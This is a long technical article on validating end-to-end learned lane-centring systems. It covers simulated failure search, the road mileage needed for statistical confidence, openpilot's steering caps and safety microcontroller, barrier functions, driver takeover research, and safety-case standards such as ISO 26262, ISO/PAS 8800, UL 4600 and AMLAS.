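Testers can also use software to search for roads on which a controller fails. Ul Haq and colleagues described each scenario with 32 settings, such as the shape of the road, the weather and whether the fog lights were on. These settings allow more than four billion combinations, and one simulation could take 20 to 30 minutes, so testing them all would take a single computer at least 150,000 years. They instead used software to choose 90 scenarios in which every pair of values occurs together at least once.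 This method finds a failure that needs two conditions, such as rain and a bend, but can miss one that also needs a third, such as worn paint.

A search program can look for failures more directly. It describes a road as a list of curvatures, runs the simulated car along it and records the largest offset. It then keeps the roads with the largest offsets, changes some of their curvatures slightly and repeats the test. After many rounds, it has collected roads on which this particular controller produces large offsets.

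The program that generates test roads needs limits, or it will produce roads that no car could follow. At 30 m/s, a bend with a 100 m radius requires a sideways acceleration of 9 m/s², close to the most that ordinary tyres can provide on dry asphalt, so leaving the lane there is not evidence of a faulty controller. The share of generated roads that end in failure is also not a failure rate for real driving, because the program selects difficult roads. To calculate that rate, engineers would have to know how common such roads are.

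### Do simulated failures happen on the road?

Ul Haq and colleagues matched 92 simulated drives with stretches of real video that had similar steering, and compared each network's error on the two. For two of the three networks, the errors were within 2.5 degrees of each other in about 96% of pairs. For the third, only 66% of pairs were that close, and in all the others the error was larger on the simulated images. Testing that network in simulation would therefore tend to produce false alarms.

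The evidence is narrower than their conclusion that simulated images are a reliable substitute for real ones. The comparison was open-loop, so it does not show that a car that leaves its lane in the simulator would also leave it on the road. All the real video was shot in sunny weather, so it does not support the simulator's snow or fog. The 2.5-degree threshold is also as generous for this comparison as it was as a pass mark.

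Engineers could check the simulator directly by running the same controller on the same stretches of road in simulation and on a test track. They would need to include a sample of the roads that the controller passed in simulation, because testing only the simulated failures would reveal false alarms but miss the dangerous cases, where the controller stays in its lane in simulation but not in reality. NVIDIA's simulator can also replay the recording of a real failure, which gives an easier but partial check. If the simulated car stays in its lane during the replay, the simulator is failing to reproduce something that contributed to the real failure. This check is worth repeating for each new network, because results from NVIDIA's simulator tracked road performance for years before networks learned to exploit the distortion in its images.

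### How many kilometres are enough

Road testing avoids these doubts about simulators, but rare failures take a very long distance to measure. If failures occur independently and at a constant rate, the probability of driving a distance D without one is

e^(−D / M)

where M is the true mean distance between failures. This falls to 5% when D is three times M. A failure-free drive therefore supports, at 95% confidence, only a mean of at least a third of its length. NVIDIA's first motorway test in 2016 covered 10 miles (16 km) without an intervention, which supports a mean above about 5 km.

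With one failure, the formula becomes

e^(−D / M) × (1 + D / M) = 0.05

and D / M is 4.74. One intervention in 1,300 km thus supports only a mean above about 270 km. Bojarski and colleagues' average of 500 km fits the trip comfortably, since a system with that mean would get through 1,300 km with at most one intervention about 27% of the time. A mean of several thousand kilometres would fit as well.

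Showing that a system has fewer than one failure per million kilometres takes much longer:

| Failures during the test | Distance needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million km |
| 1 | 4.7 million km |
| 2 | 6.3 million km |
| 5 | 10.5 million km |

One car driving day and night at 30 m/s would need more than three years to cover 3 million km. A system that only just meets the target would have a 5% chance of passing the test, which requires covering that distance without a failure. Even a system that fails on average once in 10 million km would have a 26% chance of failing the test.

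These figures are optimistic because they assume that failures are independent. A controller that fails at one badly marked exit will probably fail there every time, so driving past it 100 times is closer to one test than to 100. NVIDIA's trip to North Carolina and back presumably used much the same roads in both directions. A million kilometres on a few commuter routes is weaker evidence than the same distance spread over a country.

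Near misses give more information per kilometre than line crossings. If the example car comes within 20 cm of a line once every 1,000 km, 100,000 km will contain about 100 such events, enough to show whether a new version is better or worse. Extrapolating from near misses to line crossings is risky, because ordinary wandering may produce most near misses, while the car leaves its lane suddenly when it misreads an exit or follows an old lane marking.

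### What an update does to old mileage

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same. After a software update, the distance driven with the old version counts only to the extent that the new version behaves the same way. Retraining is the clearest case, because Codevilla and colleagues found that their networks drove differently even when they changed only the random starting weights and the order of the data.

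Smaller updates can also make the car drive worse, even when each part improves by its own measure. NVIDIA's distance between failures depended on both the network and the separate controller that followed the network's path. When engineers made the controller follow that path more faithfully, performance could temporarily fall because the looser version had been smoothing over errors in the path.

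Engineers can recover some of the lost evidence by running both versions on the same recordings, recovery grid and difficult roads, and examining every case where they differ. Close agreement makes the earlier mileage more relevant, but there is no fixed rule for how much of it to count. The tests also cover only situations that someone thought to include.

A large fleet collects new distance quickly. A thousand cars that each cover 15,000 km a year with the system steering would take about two and a half months to reach 3 million km. If the manufacturer releases an update every three months, the evidence for each version is complete only about two weeks before the next one replaces it. Customers will have driven almost all of that distance before anyone knows the result.

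## Steering limits and driver supervision

Retraining replaces the neural network but can leave the code between it and the steering motor unchanged. If that code limits how hard and how quickly the system can steer, tests of the limits stay valid from one release to the next. comma.ai relies on this separation in openpilot. Its post *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* gives three principles: the driver must always pay attention, the driver must be able to take back control immediately, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react. None of openpilot's functional safety, meaning its protection against malfunctions, is supposed to depend on the neural network, so users may swap in their own models if they don't change the limiting code or the driver monitoring.

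### Caps on steering

openpilot sends only the commands meant for driver assistance functions, so the manufacturer's torque cap, which lets the driver overpower the system, applies as well as its own. A second kind of cap limits how quickly the torque or wheel angle can change. For certain Toyotas, comma.ai lets sideways acceleration build up at about 2 m/s³ and fall at about 3.5 m/s³, so the system can let go faster than it can pull.

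Two further caps apply to the car's motion. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2014), the international standard for lane keeping assistance numbered ISO 11270, limits the sideways acceleration that the system causes to 3 m/s². It also recommends a limit of 5 m/s³ on jerk, the rate at which that acceleration changes, averaged over half a second. The driver must be able to override the system at any time by turning the wheel. (Lane centring has a standard of its own, ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2018), numbered ISO 21717, with clauses on operational limits and driver monitoring, but comma.ai's documentation cites the older one.)

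Sideways acceleration is speed² × curvature, so a fixed cap on it allows different wheel angles at different speeds. With a wheelbase of 2.7 m, 3 m/s² corresponds to a front wheel angle of about 0.5 degrees at 30 m/s and 2 degrees at 15 m/s. A fixed angle cap would be too loose on the motorway or too tight in town. According to *openpilot 0.9.9*, when comma.ai added support for Teslas in 2025, it redesigned its limits for cars steered by angle commands so that they allow the same acceleration and jerk at all speeds.

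Such a cap depends on an accurate speed measurement. If the measured speed is half the true speed, the code allows four times the intended acceleration. comma.ai once tested something similar on a closed airstrip. It put a Prius's steering into parking mode, which allows high torque, while the car was moving fast, and the engineer thought the car was going to flip.

### How much time the caps buy

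comma.ai's documentation page *Safety* translates the ISO limits into 0.9 seconds of maximum steering to move the car one metre sideways. The page gives no derivation, but the figure fits a literal reading of the standard. An average jerk of 5 m/s³ over half a second allows the acceleration to rise by 2.5 m/s² in that time, even in a single jump. If it jumps to 2.5 m/s² at once and to 3 m/s² half a second later, the car has moved one metre after 0.88 seconds.

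The example car has only 0.85 m to spare. At 3 m/s², a wrong command uses this up in the 0.75 seconds calculated earlier, and at 1 m/s² it takes about 1.3 seconds. The driver has to act sooner than that, because by then the car is also moving sideways and needs room to stop. If the driver starts to correct after t seconds, the car's largest offset is

½ × a × t² × (1 + a / b)

where a is the sideways acceleration from the wrong command and b is the acceleration with which the driver steers back. The table uses 3 m/s² for b. Its last two columns show what the system gives up when the cap is lower.

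| Cap on sideways acceleration | Wrong command reaches the line after | Driver must start correcting within | Sharpest bend at 30 m/s | Largest heading error it can correct from the lane centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s² | 1.8 s | 1.7 s | 1,800 m radius | 1.8 degrees |
| 1 m/s² | 1.3 s | 1.1 s | 900 m | 2.5 degrees |
| 2 m/s² | 0.9 s | 0.7 s | 450 m | 3.5 degrees |
| 3 m/s² | 0.75 s | 0.5 s | 300 m | 4.3 degrees |

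Half a second gives a driver very little time to react, even with both hands on the wheel. A cap of 1 m/s² roughly doubles the time, but a bend with a 1,000 m radius already uses 0.9 m/s² of it. The remaining 0.1 m/s² can stop an outward drift from the lane centre only if the heading error is below about 0.8 degrees. A controller that has learned to recover may therefore be unable to do so because the code limits its steering command. openpilot shows the driver an arc that fills as the steering approaches its limit, which gives some warning that the car may run wide.

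Drivers also have reason to dislike strong interventions. Deylen's *Quantifying User Experience of Lane Support Systems* describes research at ANCAP, the Australasian car safety rating programme, in which the signs of a poor user experience included large or rapid steering changes and a high torque needed to override them.

None of these caps stops a slow drift. The constant steering error described earlier takes the car out of its lane in 4.3 seconds but reaches only 3% of the ISO limit. The caps only prevent excessive steering, so they don't protect against steering too little, which is the typical failure of a behaviour-cloned controller.

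### Code that engineers can test fully

openpilot enforces its limits in a separate microcontroller, the panda, which sits between the main computer and the car. The README of *opendbc*, comma.ai's software library for communicating with cars, describes how it works. When the panda powers up, it blocks all messages to the car until software selects a safety mode. In modes that allow steering, a variable called "controls_allowed" decides whether control messages may pass. Turning on cruise control sets it, and cancelling cruise control or pressing the brake clears it.

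Most of the other checks compare a number with a threshold, so the tests can focus on values near it. If the cap is 3 m/s², commands just below, at and just above it will expose a wrong comparison, and a thousand values around 1 m/s² add nothing. Testing only around the thresholds cut comma.ai's test time by 31%, according to the *openpilot 0.11* notes.

The company runs these tests for every supported car variant and requires them to execute every line of the safety code. Other tools check the code against MISRA C, a set of programming rules for safety-critical software. Mutation testing checks the tests themselves by deliberately introducing errors into the safety code, such as changing "greater than" to "less than". At least one test should then fail. comma.ai's new version of this check takes 30 seconds instead of 45 minutes, so developers can run it after every change.

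No comparable test exists for the network, whose input has 40,755 colour values even at 209 by 65 pixels. But a test can execute every line of code without trying every sequence of commands, and confirming a cap of 3 m/s² does not show that a driver can cope with that acceleration.

The safety model also assumes that the system can always stop steering. According to *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, "doing nothing is always a safe option" in a Level 2 system. That is nearly true on a straight road, but doing nothing is safe only if the driver is ready to steer. In the 1,000 m bend, the example car crosses the line after about 1.4 seconds without steering, so the driver has to start correcting within about 1.2 seconds. ISO 11270 requires lane keeping to fade out smoothly when the system goes into stand-by, which gives the driver a little longer.

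### Backup controllers

A backup controller can steer for a while. The usual arrangement combines the learned controller, a simpler backup that engineers can analyse, and a switch between them. The switch has to act while the backup can still keep the car in its lane.

Suppose the example car's heading is off by 1 degree, so it drifts towards the line at 0.52 m/s, and the backup takes 0.3 seconds to have any effect. The car drifts 16 cm in that time. Stopping the drift at 3 m/s² takes another 5 cm, so the switch can act as late as about 64 cm off centre. With lateral acceleration capped at 1 m/s², stopping takes 14 cm and the switch has to act by 55 cm.

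On unmarked roads, a backup that normally follows painted lines would need another way to locate the lane, such as a precise map and satellite positioning. The car may already have a partial backup from a different manufacturer. On supported Teslas, for example, the factory lane keep assist stays available alongside openpilot.

### Barrier functions

A switch hands over all of the steering at once. A barrier function allows smaller corrections. It is a formula h that is positive while the car is safe and zero at the edge of safety, and the software allows only commands that satisfy

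dh/dt ≥ −α × h

The car must approach the edge more slowly as it gets closer. For the left-hand line, h can be the remaining margin, 0.85 m minus the offset. The condition then limits the car's sideways speed towards the line to α times this margin.

With α = 1 per second, a car 40 cm off centre is 45 cm from the line and may drift towards it at no more than 0.45 m/s. A heading error of 1 degree gives a drift of 0.52 m/s, so the software changes the network's command just enough to bring the drift down to the limit. At 10 cm from the line, the limit is 0.1 m/s. A car that starts from the centre and follows this limit never needs more than 0.85 m/s² of sideways acceleration on top of what the bend requires. Steering takes time to change the sideways speed, so a practical version has to start correcting before the car reaches the limit.

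The mathematics guarantees that h stays positive if the car moves as modelled and h is measured correctly. If perception places the line 30 cm too far away, the software lets the car go 30 cm over it. Engineers can subtract the largest expected error from the margin, which leaves 55 cm in this case, but they have to know that error. Where old roadworks markings are still visible, a barrier function based on the wrong line could override a network that was steering correctly.

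### Constraints on controllers learned from people

*Safe Imitation Learning on Real-Life Highway Data for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (Acerbo, Alirezaei and colleagues, 2021) used barrier functions during training instead of on the road. The data came from one person driving a Toyota Prius for about half an hour along 29 km of highway-like road. The network received the lane lines and the distance and speed of the car ahead, and output a few points that define a smooth path. Such a path cannot leave the polygon formed by its points, so the whole path stays inside the lane if the points do.

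For each point and each lane line, training added a penalty of

1,000 × ln(1 + e^z)

where z is how far the point lies beyond the allowed position, and is negative inside the lane. With distances in metres and the example car's dimensions, the penalties for the two lines roughly add a constant plus 210 × offset² near the lane centre. The ordinary imitation error also grows with the square of a distance, but with a factor of 1. The barrier therefore acts less like a wall at the lane line than like a strong pull towards the centre, which is the correction that human recordings teach so weakly.

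Penalising bad paths in training discourages them but does not prevent them in use. In simulation, a network trained by plain behaviour cloning left the lane after a few seconds, while the network trained with penalties stayed in it. On a simulated bend with a 500 m radius, the network trained with penalties also did better overall, but it still broke a limit in three scenarios, all with the car ahead close to its slowest speed.

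A second system enforced its limits while the car was driving. In *MPC-based Imitation Learning for Safe and Human-like Autonomous Driving*, Acerbo, Swevers and colleagues (2022) made a model predictive controller the last stage of the system. The controller looks about two seconds ahead and rejects any plan that leaves the lane. Human driving in a simulator determined only its driving style, such as how far to the right it drives. In test drives at 50 km/h, the system had no boundary violations, compared with 90 for a network without the constraint. It also matched the human path more closely than that network did.

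The boundary in that test applies to the middle of the car, though, so a car can stay within it with half its width in the next lane. The test also gave the controller the car's position and the road's curvature, which a camera-based system has to estimate.

### A proof that depends on one rule

Formal verification proves that a property holds in every case a model allows, while testing covers only the cases someone tried. *Learning a Safety Verifiable Adaptive Cruise Controller from Human Driving Data* (Lin, Verwer and Dolan, 2019) applies formal verification to speed control. The controller learned from recordings of people following other cars on a highway. It switches between a few modes, each with a simple formula for acceleration, which makes it far easier to verify than a large neural network.

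The program SpaceEx calculated a set containing every state that the two cars could reach. The car in front could do anything within fixed limits on speed and braking. If no state in the set is a collision, the cars cannot collide in the model.

The learned controller failed. People rarely come close to crashing, so the recordings contained no emergency braking, and the simplest version of the controller never brakes harder than about 1.7 m/s², although the car could brake at 4 m/s². The controller passed after it was given a rule to brake fully when the time gap to the car in front falls below a threshold, such as two seconds. Its simulated journeys stayed about as close to the human ones as before, but its braking was more abrupt.

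In the most informative experiment, a control, a follower that accelerated and braked at random within the car's physical limits also passed once it had the rule. On the highway, the car in front never drove below 22 m/s in the model and the follower never drove above 33 m/s. Braking at 4 m/s² removes the largest possible speed difference, 11 m/s, in about 15 m, while a follower using a two-second rule at 33 m/s starts braking at 66 m. The rule therefore provides the safety, and the learned part makes the driving human-like.

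This is a good way to divide the work, but the proof holds only under the assumptions that distance and speed are known exactly, braking has no delay, and the highway has no stationary cars. The last assumption would exclude the kind of crash for which the US road safety agency is investigating openpilot.

An equivalent proof for lane keeping would be difficult because of the camera. Engineers can prove that a controller with a known gain and damping stays within 0.85 m if its estimate of the offset is never wrong by more than, say, 30 cm. But they can't prove the 30 cm limit in the same way, because they can't specify every image a camera might record half a metre from the lane centre. They have to support it with separate measurements for each kind of road and weather. Lin and colleagues add that existing proofs for neural networks mostly cover one step at a time, and that chaining many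 steps makes the calculated range of outcomes very wide.

### How fast drivers take over

The driver is the remaining protection against slow drift and anything else the backup cannot handle. comma.ai's *Safety* page describes the driver's alertness as necessary but not sufficient.

In a 2017 simulator study, *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people to resume control at 70 mph when there was no emergency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, with a median of about 4.6 seconds when they had only been watching the road and about 6 when they had another task. People react faster in an emergency, so these times don't predict how quickly drivers would respond to a swerve. They are more relevant to gentle failures, and even the 4.3-second drift would have been too fast for half of the people who were only watching the road.

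The drivers in that study also received a request to take over. A lane centring system that does not detect its own error gives no such request, so the driver has to notice the error before taking over. Drivers may well take longer to notice missing steering than a jerk of the wheel, because nothing happens when the wheel should start to turn.

Drivers who are watching the road may still fail to intervene. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour. At the end, the car in front moved aside to reveal an obstacle, and the automation did not respond. Reminders had kept people's eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of the 76 crashed while looking at the obstacle, apparently because they expected the car to avoid it. The test did not involve a lane departure,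 but a drift towards the line is less noticeable than an object in the road.

### Monitoring hands, eyes and phones

Cars monitor the driver mainly through a steering sensor, which can detect torque from the driver's hands, and a camera, which can follow the head and eyes. openpilot uses both, although comma.ai accepts modified versions with only one of them. Having hands on the wheel shortens the physical part of a takeover but doesn't show that the driver is looking ahead. A camera shows where the driver is looking, but Victor's result shows the limits of this information.

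In 2026 comma.ai released a new camera network for detecting phone use. The company hand-labelled 1,000 images of drivers with and without a phone in use, and collected 80 harder images in which a phone was mounted on the dashboard but not in use. At a setting that produced no false alarms on the 80 images, the network detected about half of the actual phone use. These figures are for single images, and a monitor that watches for several seconds has more chances to detect phone use. They still show the same trade-off between missed cases and false alarms as the monitors for unfamiliar roads.

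comma.ai also compared phone use on 71 devices over 60 days before the change and 20 days after it. Phone use fell significantly while openpilot was steering and slightly while it was not. That is encouraging, since the aim is to change what people do and not merely to detect it. But the comparison had no control group, the devices ran early versions of the software, and the same network that triggered the alerts also measured the result. A driver who learned to hold the phone out of the camera's view would count as an improvement.

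### Does better steering make supervision worse?

*Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* argues that a supervisor who almost never has to intervene stops watching for problems, and that expecting an instant reaction to a rare failure means asking people to be "superhuman". Telling supervisors to pay attention is not enough. MITRE (2021), a US non-profit research organisation, likewise concluded that untrained drivers make poor safety operators and that relying on a human backup is insufficient as the technology advances.

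The best-known contrary evidence comes from *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT. They filmed Tesla owners driving about 112,000 miles with Autopilot and examined nearly 19,000 occasions when it was switched off. They concluded that trust in the system had not stopped the owners from supervising it effectively. The owners had volunteered to be filmed, which may have made them more careful.

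The two findings are compatible. Autopilot owners at that time had a reason to intervene every few miles, while Victor's participants had half an hour without a problem. NVIDIA's 2020 system averaged one motorway takeover every four and a half hours. If a controller were ten times better, someone who used it for an hour a day would have to intervene about once every six or seven weeks. Fridman's result is little evidence of how well drivers would supervise at that rate.

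The number of lane departures depends on how often the steering fails and on the share of failures that the driver misses, so better steering can make up for worse supervision. Suppose a system fails every 500 km and the driver misses 2% of the failures. The car then leaves its lane once every 25,000 km. If a better system fails every 5,000 km and a less attentive driver misses 10% of the failures, the car leaves its lane once every 50,000 km. If that driver misses more than 20%, the car leaves its lane more often than it did with the first system.

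This calculation counts only steering failures, so it overstates the benefit of better steering. The driver must also respond to hazards such as a stationary lorry ahead, and smoother lane keeping does not make the car brake for them. If good steering leads drivers to look away, it can reduce lane departures and still increase crashes overall.

Manufacturers could measure part of this effect. They could count takeovers that correct the steering as failures that drivers caught, and lane departures with the system engaged as failures that drivers missed. Comparing the two counts across software versions would show whether drivers miss a larger share of failures as the steering improves.

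## The safety case and its evidence

Test results, steering limits and driver monitoring each cover part of what could go wrong with a learned lane centring system. A safety case combines them into one argument. UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous vehicles, defines a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Wagner and Carlan (2024) explain in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* that these arguments are usually inductive, so even correct evidence makes the conclusion likely rather than certain.

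Engineers start from one overall claim and split it into narrower claims until a test result, an analysis or a document can support each one directly. They also look for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim could be false despite its evidence. For example, if a controller recovers from half a metre off centre in every test, but all the tests took place on roads with freshly painted lane markings, one defeater is that it may not recover where the markings are worn.

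### Four standards and a method

| Framework | What it covers | Example in lane centring |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electronics and software | A broken sensor makes the motor steer too hard |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards without a fault, including foreseeable misuse | Low sun hides a lane line and the car drifts |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components in road vehicles | The training data contains no worn markings |
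| UL 4600 | The safety case for a whole autonomous vehicle | An update makes part of the argument out of date |
| AMLAS | The safety case for one learned component | The network corrects offsets too weakly |

ISO 26262 grades each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily people could avoid it. The grades run from Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) D for the most serious hazards down to ASIL A, and hazards below A need only ordinary quality management. For lane centring, the grade depends partly on how well drivers supervise the system.

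The standard also requires independent mechanisms that detect and control faults. *Taming Silent Failures* proposes that a monitor running beside a network could count as one. The proposal is reasonable only to the extent that the monitor catches the network's failures, and every monitor described earlier either missed some failures or gave many false alarms.

A car can meet ISO 26262 in full and still follow an old roadworks line out of its lane, because nothing has malfunctioned. ISO 21448 covers this kind of hazard. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, describe its process, which in outline is:

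1. Engineers write down what the function should do and analyse the risks.
2. For each unacceptable risk, they look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or a leftover line.
3. They test the system in the hazardous situations they know about.
4. They search for unknown hazardous situations and add any they find to the list.
5. They change the function until the remaining risk is small enough.

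The new banners at NVIDIA's Las Vegas course were an unknown triggering condition until the car failed to stay in its lane.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both standards to AI. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) first separates the parts of a system that stay under ISO 26262 from those that need ISO/PAS 8800. In lane centring, the code that caps the steering would stay under ISO 26262, and the trained network would come under ISO/PAS 8800. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), engineers should derive the network's safety requirements from sources including the range of inputs it will receive and the weaknesses that appear in operation.

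*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component, and that this has not happened for Level 3 systems. Level 2 has a similar gap, because the acceptable error rate for the network depends on how many of its failures the driver catches.

UL 4600 lists topics that a safety case should consider and emphasises the effects of changes to the system. It addresses autonomous vehicles, so the maker of a Level 2 system would be using its method outside its scope. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Warwick and the driving software company Wayve, describes end-to-end driving as difficult to justify by standards alone because it lacks validated standards.

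*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York, 2021) is more specific about how to assure a neural network. Its six stages cover scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment, and each produces part of the safety argument. Engineers who find a problem in one stage may have to return to an earlier one.

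### No single correct answer for each image

The AMLAS team's worked example is a network that finds stop signs. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, require it to detect a sign correctly in 95% of the images taken within 80 metres. A person can check each result by looking at the image.

Nobody can judge a single steering command as right or wrong on its own, because many different curvatures would keep the car in its lane, and whether one of them is acceptable depends on the commands that follow. A curvature error of 0.0005 per metre does no harm in a single image, but takes the example car out of its lane if it lasts 1.9 seconds.

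Recordings of human steering show what drivers did, which may differ from what a lane keeping system has to do. For example, a driver may ignore a 10 cm offset or cut a bend. In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they have specified. When a system learns to steer end to end, this gap covers almost the whole task.

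A team from Bosch and the University of York suggests a way to narrow it. Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, point out that developers choose machine learning precisely because it needs no detailed specification. They specify a contract instead:

P(guarantee holds | assumptions hold) > required probability

For lane centring, the assumptions could be that the car is on a permitted road, within 60 cm of the lane centre and pointing at most 1 degree towards the nearer line. The guarantee could be that the car returns to its normal position without touching a line. This specifies the outcome without prescribing the steering command for each image. The network still learns from human driving, but its safety is no longer judged by how closely it matches that driving.

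### From a hazard to a requirement

AMLAS starts from the safety requirements for the whole vehicle, so engineers need a hazard analysis first. Reddy (2019), in *Road Infrastructure Requirements for Improved Performance of Lane Assistance Systems*, applied a method called STPA to production lane keeping systems. The analyst draws the system's controllers and the commands they give, then looks for ways each command could be unsafe. For lane centring, the system might give no correction while the car drifts, or stop steering halfway through a bend. The analyst then works out what could cause each unsafe command and writes requirements to prevent it.

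Some of Reddy's requirements concern the road, such as a sufficient transition between consecutive bends and strong contrast only where there are lane markings. A car maker cannot enforce these, so a safety case has to treat them as assumptions. The car maker can keep these assumptions valid by restricting the system to roads that meet them.

Hawkins and colleagues let engineers require less of the network when a human oversees it, provided they account for people's tendency to rely too much on automation. Suppose the manufacturer accepts one uncorrected lane departure per million km. If drivers correct 90% of steering failures in time, the steering can fail at most once per 100,000 km, but if they correct only 80%, the limit tightens to once per 200,000 km.

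The second AMLAS stage turns such a target into requirements that engineers can measure on the network. It calls for at least one on performance and one on robustness, meaning performance when conditions vary. For the example car they could be:

- **Constant error:** when the car is centred and parallel to the lane, the commanded curvature differs from the road's by at most 0.00015 per metre, averaged over two seconds.
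- **Gain:** for each metre of offset, the controller adds a correction of 0.001 to 0.002 per metre, with enough damping to prevent overshoot, up to 80 cm on either side.
- **Robustness:** both limits hold in every permitted combination of light, weather and wear of the markings.

Engineers can use the two equations of motion to check whether the guarantee holds with these numbers. In one example, a car starts 60 cm off centre, pointing 1 degree towards the line, with the largest permitted constant error pushing it outwards. It gets as far as 73 cm from centre before turning back if the gain is 0.001, and would reach 82 cm if the gain were 0.0005. At the lower gain, a steering delay of a tenth of a second would take it over the line. Delay also sets the upper limit on the gain. At 0.002, the steering starts to swing when the total delay reaches about half a second.

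Paterson and colleagues combine their three stop sign requirements into a single accuracy score of at least 0.90, and note that someone must then show that this score implies all three. For lane keeping, it is safer to keep the requirements separate, because an average could be good even if the gain were zero on one kind of road.

### What the data must contain

AMLAS gives four criteria for data: relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. They were designed mainly for classification, so they need some adaptation for steering.

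**Relevance** means the recordings match the car and the roads where it will drive. In the stop sign example, the images came from Germany and the car was for Britain, so the team planned to remove signs that British roads don't have. Lane keeping data has to match in camera height and angle, lane markings, side of the road, speed and steering delay.

**Completeness** means that the data includes every relevant combination of conditions. Paterson and colleagues list levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage, which make 1,728 combinations. Steering data must also cover positions in the lane. Nine offsets, from 80 cm left to 80 cm right, and five heading errors, from 2 degrees left to 2 degrees right, raise the total to 77,760. Many of these combinations, though not all, can occur.

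Ordinary driving will not fill this table. Under the same rough normal distribution as before, about 165 of 2.6 million images would be taken with the car more than 80 cm off centre. If 1% of the driving took place on rainy nights, only one or two of those 165 would come from a rainy night, and both could come from the same swerve. The safety case therefore needs a minimum number of separate recoveries for each group of conditions rather than a minimum number of hours.

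Most of these recoveries will be synthetic, so engineers have to record where each one came from. For an altered image, the record includes the original recording, the size of the shift, the software version and the formula for the steering label. For a simulated drive, it also includes the versions of the simulator and of the controller that was steering. When NVIDIA found that its networks were steering by image distortion, such records would have let engineers identify the training examples that contained it.

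**Balance** usually means similar numbers of examples for each class. Steering has no classes, so the manufacturer has to decide what to balance: left and right bends, offsets to either side, and corrections on straight roads. In the stop sign example, some wildlife warning signs were too rare, so the team merged them into one class. Merging all unusual lane markings in the same way could satisfy the balance criterion on paper, because the total would be large enough even if the data contained no yellow roadworks lines.

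**Accuracy** covers labels and sensors. The permitted constant error of 0.00015 per metre corresponds to a front wheel angle of 0.023 degrees, or about 0.35 degrees at a steering wheel that turns 15 times as far. If every steering sensor in the recording fleet were off by a third of a degree in the same direction, the network would learn this error, which would use up nearly the whole allowance. Random differences between the cars would largely cancel out.

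The test data also has to be separate from the training data. At 10 images a second, consecutive images are nearly identical, and a random split often puts one in the training set and the next in the test set. Engineers should split by route, so that the network cannot pass by recognising a particular bridge, and by driver, so that it cannot pass by repeating one person's habits. Neither split reveals a habit that nearly all drivers share, such as keeping to the right in bends, so the test also has to measure the distance to the lane centre.

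In *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, Picardi, Paterson and colleagues recommend a further set of data that a separate team collects and withholds from the developers until the network is final. That team deliberately looks for rare and difficult cases. For lane keeping, its set should include unaltered images from known offsets.

### Training, verification and deployment

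Developers need to record what they tried during training and why. Picardi and colleagues want this log because developers often build networks by trial and error, changing settings by hand until the results look good. The log should also include the rejected networks, because if developers train 20 versions and keep the best one, its score on the test used to choose it is partly due to luck.

The rule for selecting a network matters as much as the record of the selection. Borg and colleagues found that the selection formula involves essential trade-offs, so the whole team has to agree on it. A team that selected by open-loop error would have picked comma.ai's controller, which drifted. The team should first discard every network that breaks the limits on gain and constant error, then compare the rest on comfort or similarity to human driving.

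In the verification stage, engineers use the withheld data, closed-loop tests and, where possible, formal proof. In the deployment stage, they check that the network still meets its requirements in the car. In-car computers often store a network's weights with fewer digits than the computers that trained it. If engineers also stored the output in 8 bits, with a range wide enough for a bend of 50 m radius, adjacent output values would be 0.00016 per metre apart. Rounding alone could then account for half the permitted constant error. The team therefore has to repeat the verification tests on the car's hardware.

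Deployment also includes monitoring both the network and its hazard analysis. Paterson and colleagues report that after a prostate cancer diagnosis tool went into clinical use, hazards emerged that nobody had identified during design, and the team had to re-evaluate its hazard analysis.

### Proof for conditions nobody drove

In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) tried to prove that four small learned controllers in CARLA met a steering requirement. They trained two for a highway and two for an urban main road. In each pair, one controller learned only from clear conditions, and the other also learned from fog, night and low sun.

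They first turned the space in the lane into a steering limit:

largest tolerable steering error = 2 × wheelbase × spare distance / (speed² × time²)

Their car had 0.67 m to spare on each side and drove at 8.9 m/s. They estimated from highway drives that an error lasts 1.85 seconds before the car corrects it or leaves the lane. The limit on the error is then 0.84 degrees at the front wheels. For the example car at 30 m/s, the same formula gives only 0.085 degrees. How long an error lasts also depends on how firmly the controller corrects the car's position.

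At many points along the road, the researchers took a clear image and one in fog, at night or in low sun, from exactly the same position. A number from 0 to 1 sets the blend of the two. Bound propagation then uses the network's weights to calculate a range that is guaranteed to contain the steering output for every blend. The researchers averaged the change in steering over the lap and compared the worst possible average with the limit. The strength of the fog could differ at each point, so the calculation covers far more combinations than anyone could test by driving.

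Of the 12 cases with fog, night or low sun, the calculation agreed with the simulated drives in 10. In the other two, the car stayed in its lane but the method gave no guarantee, because a pattern of changing fog or darkness could have broken the limit.

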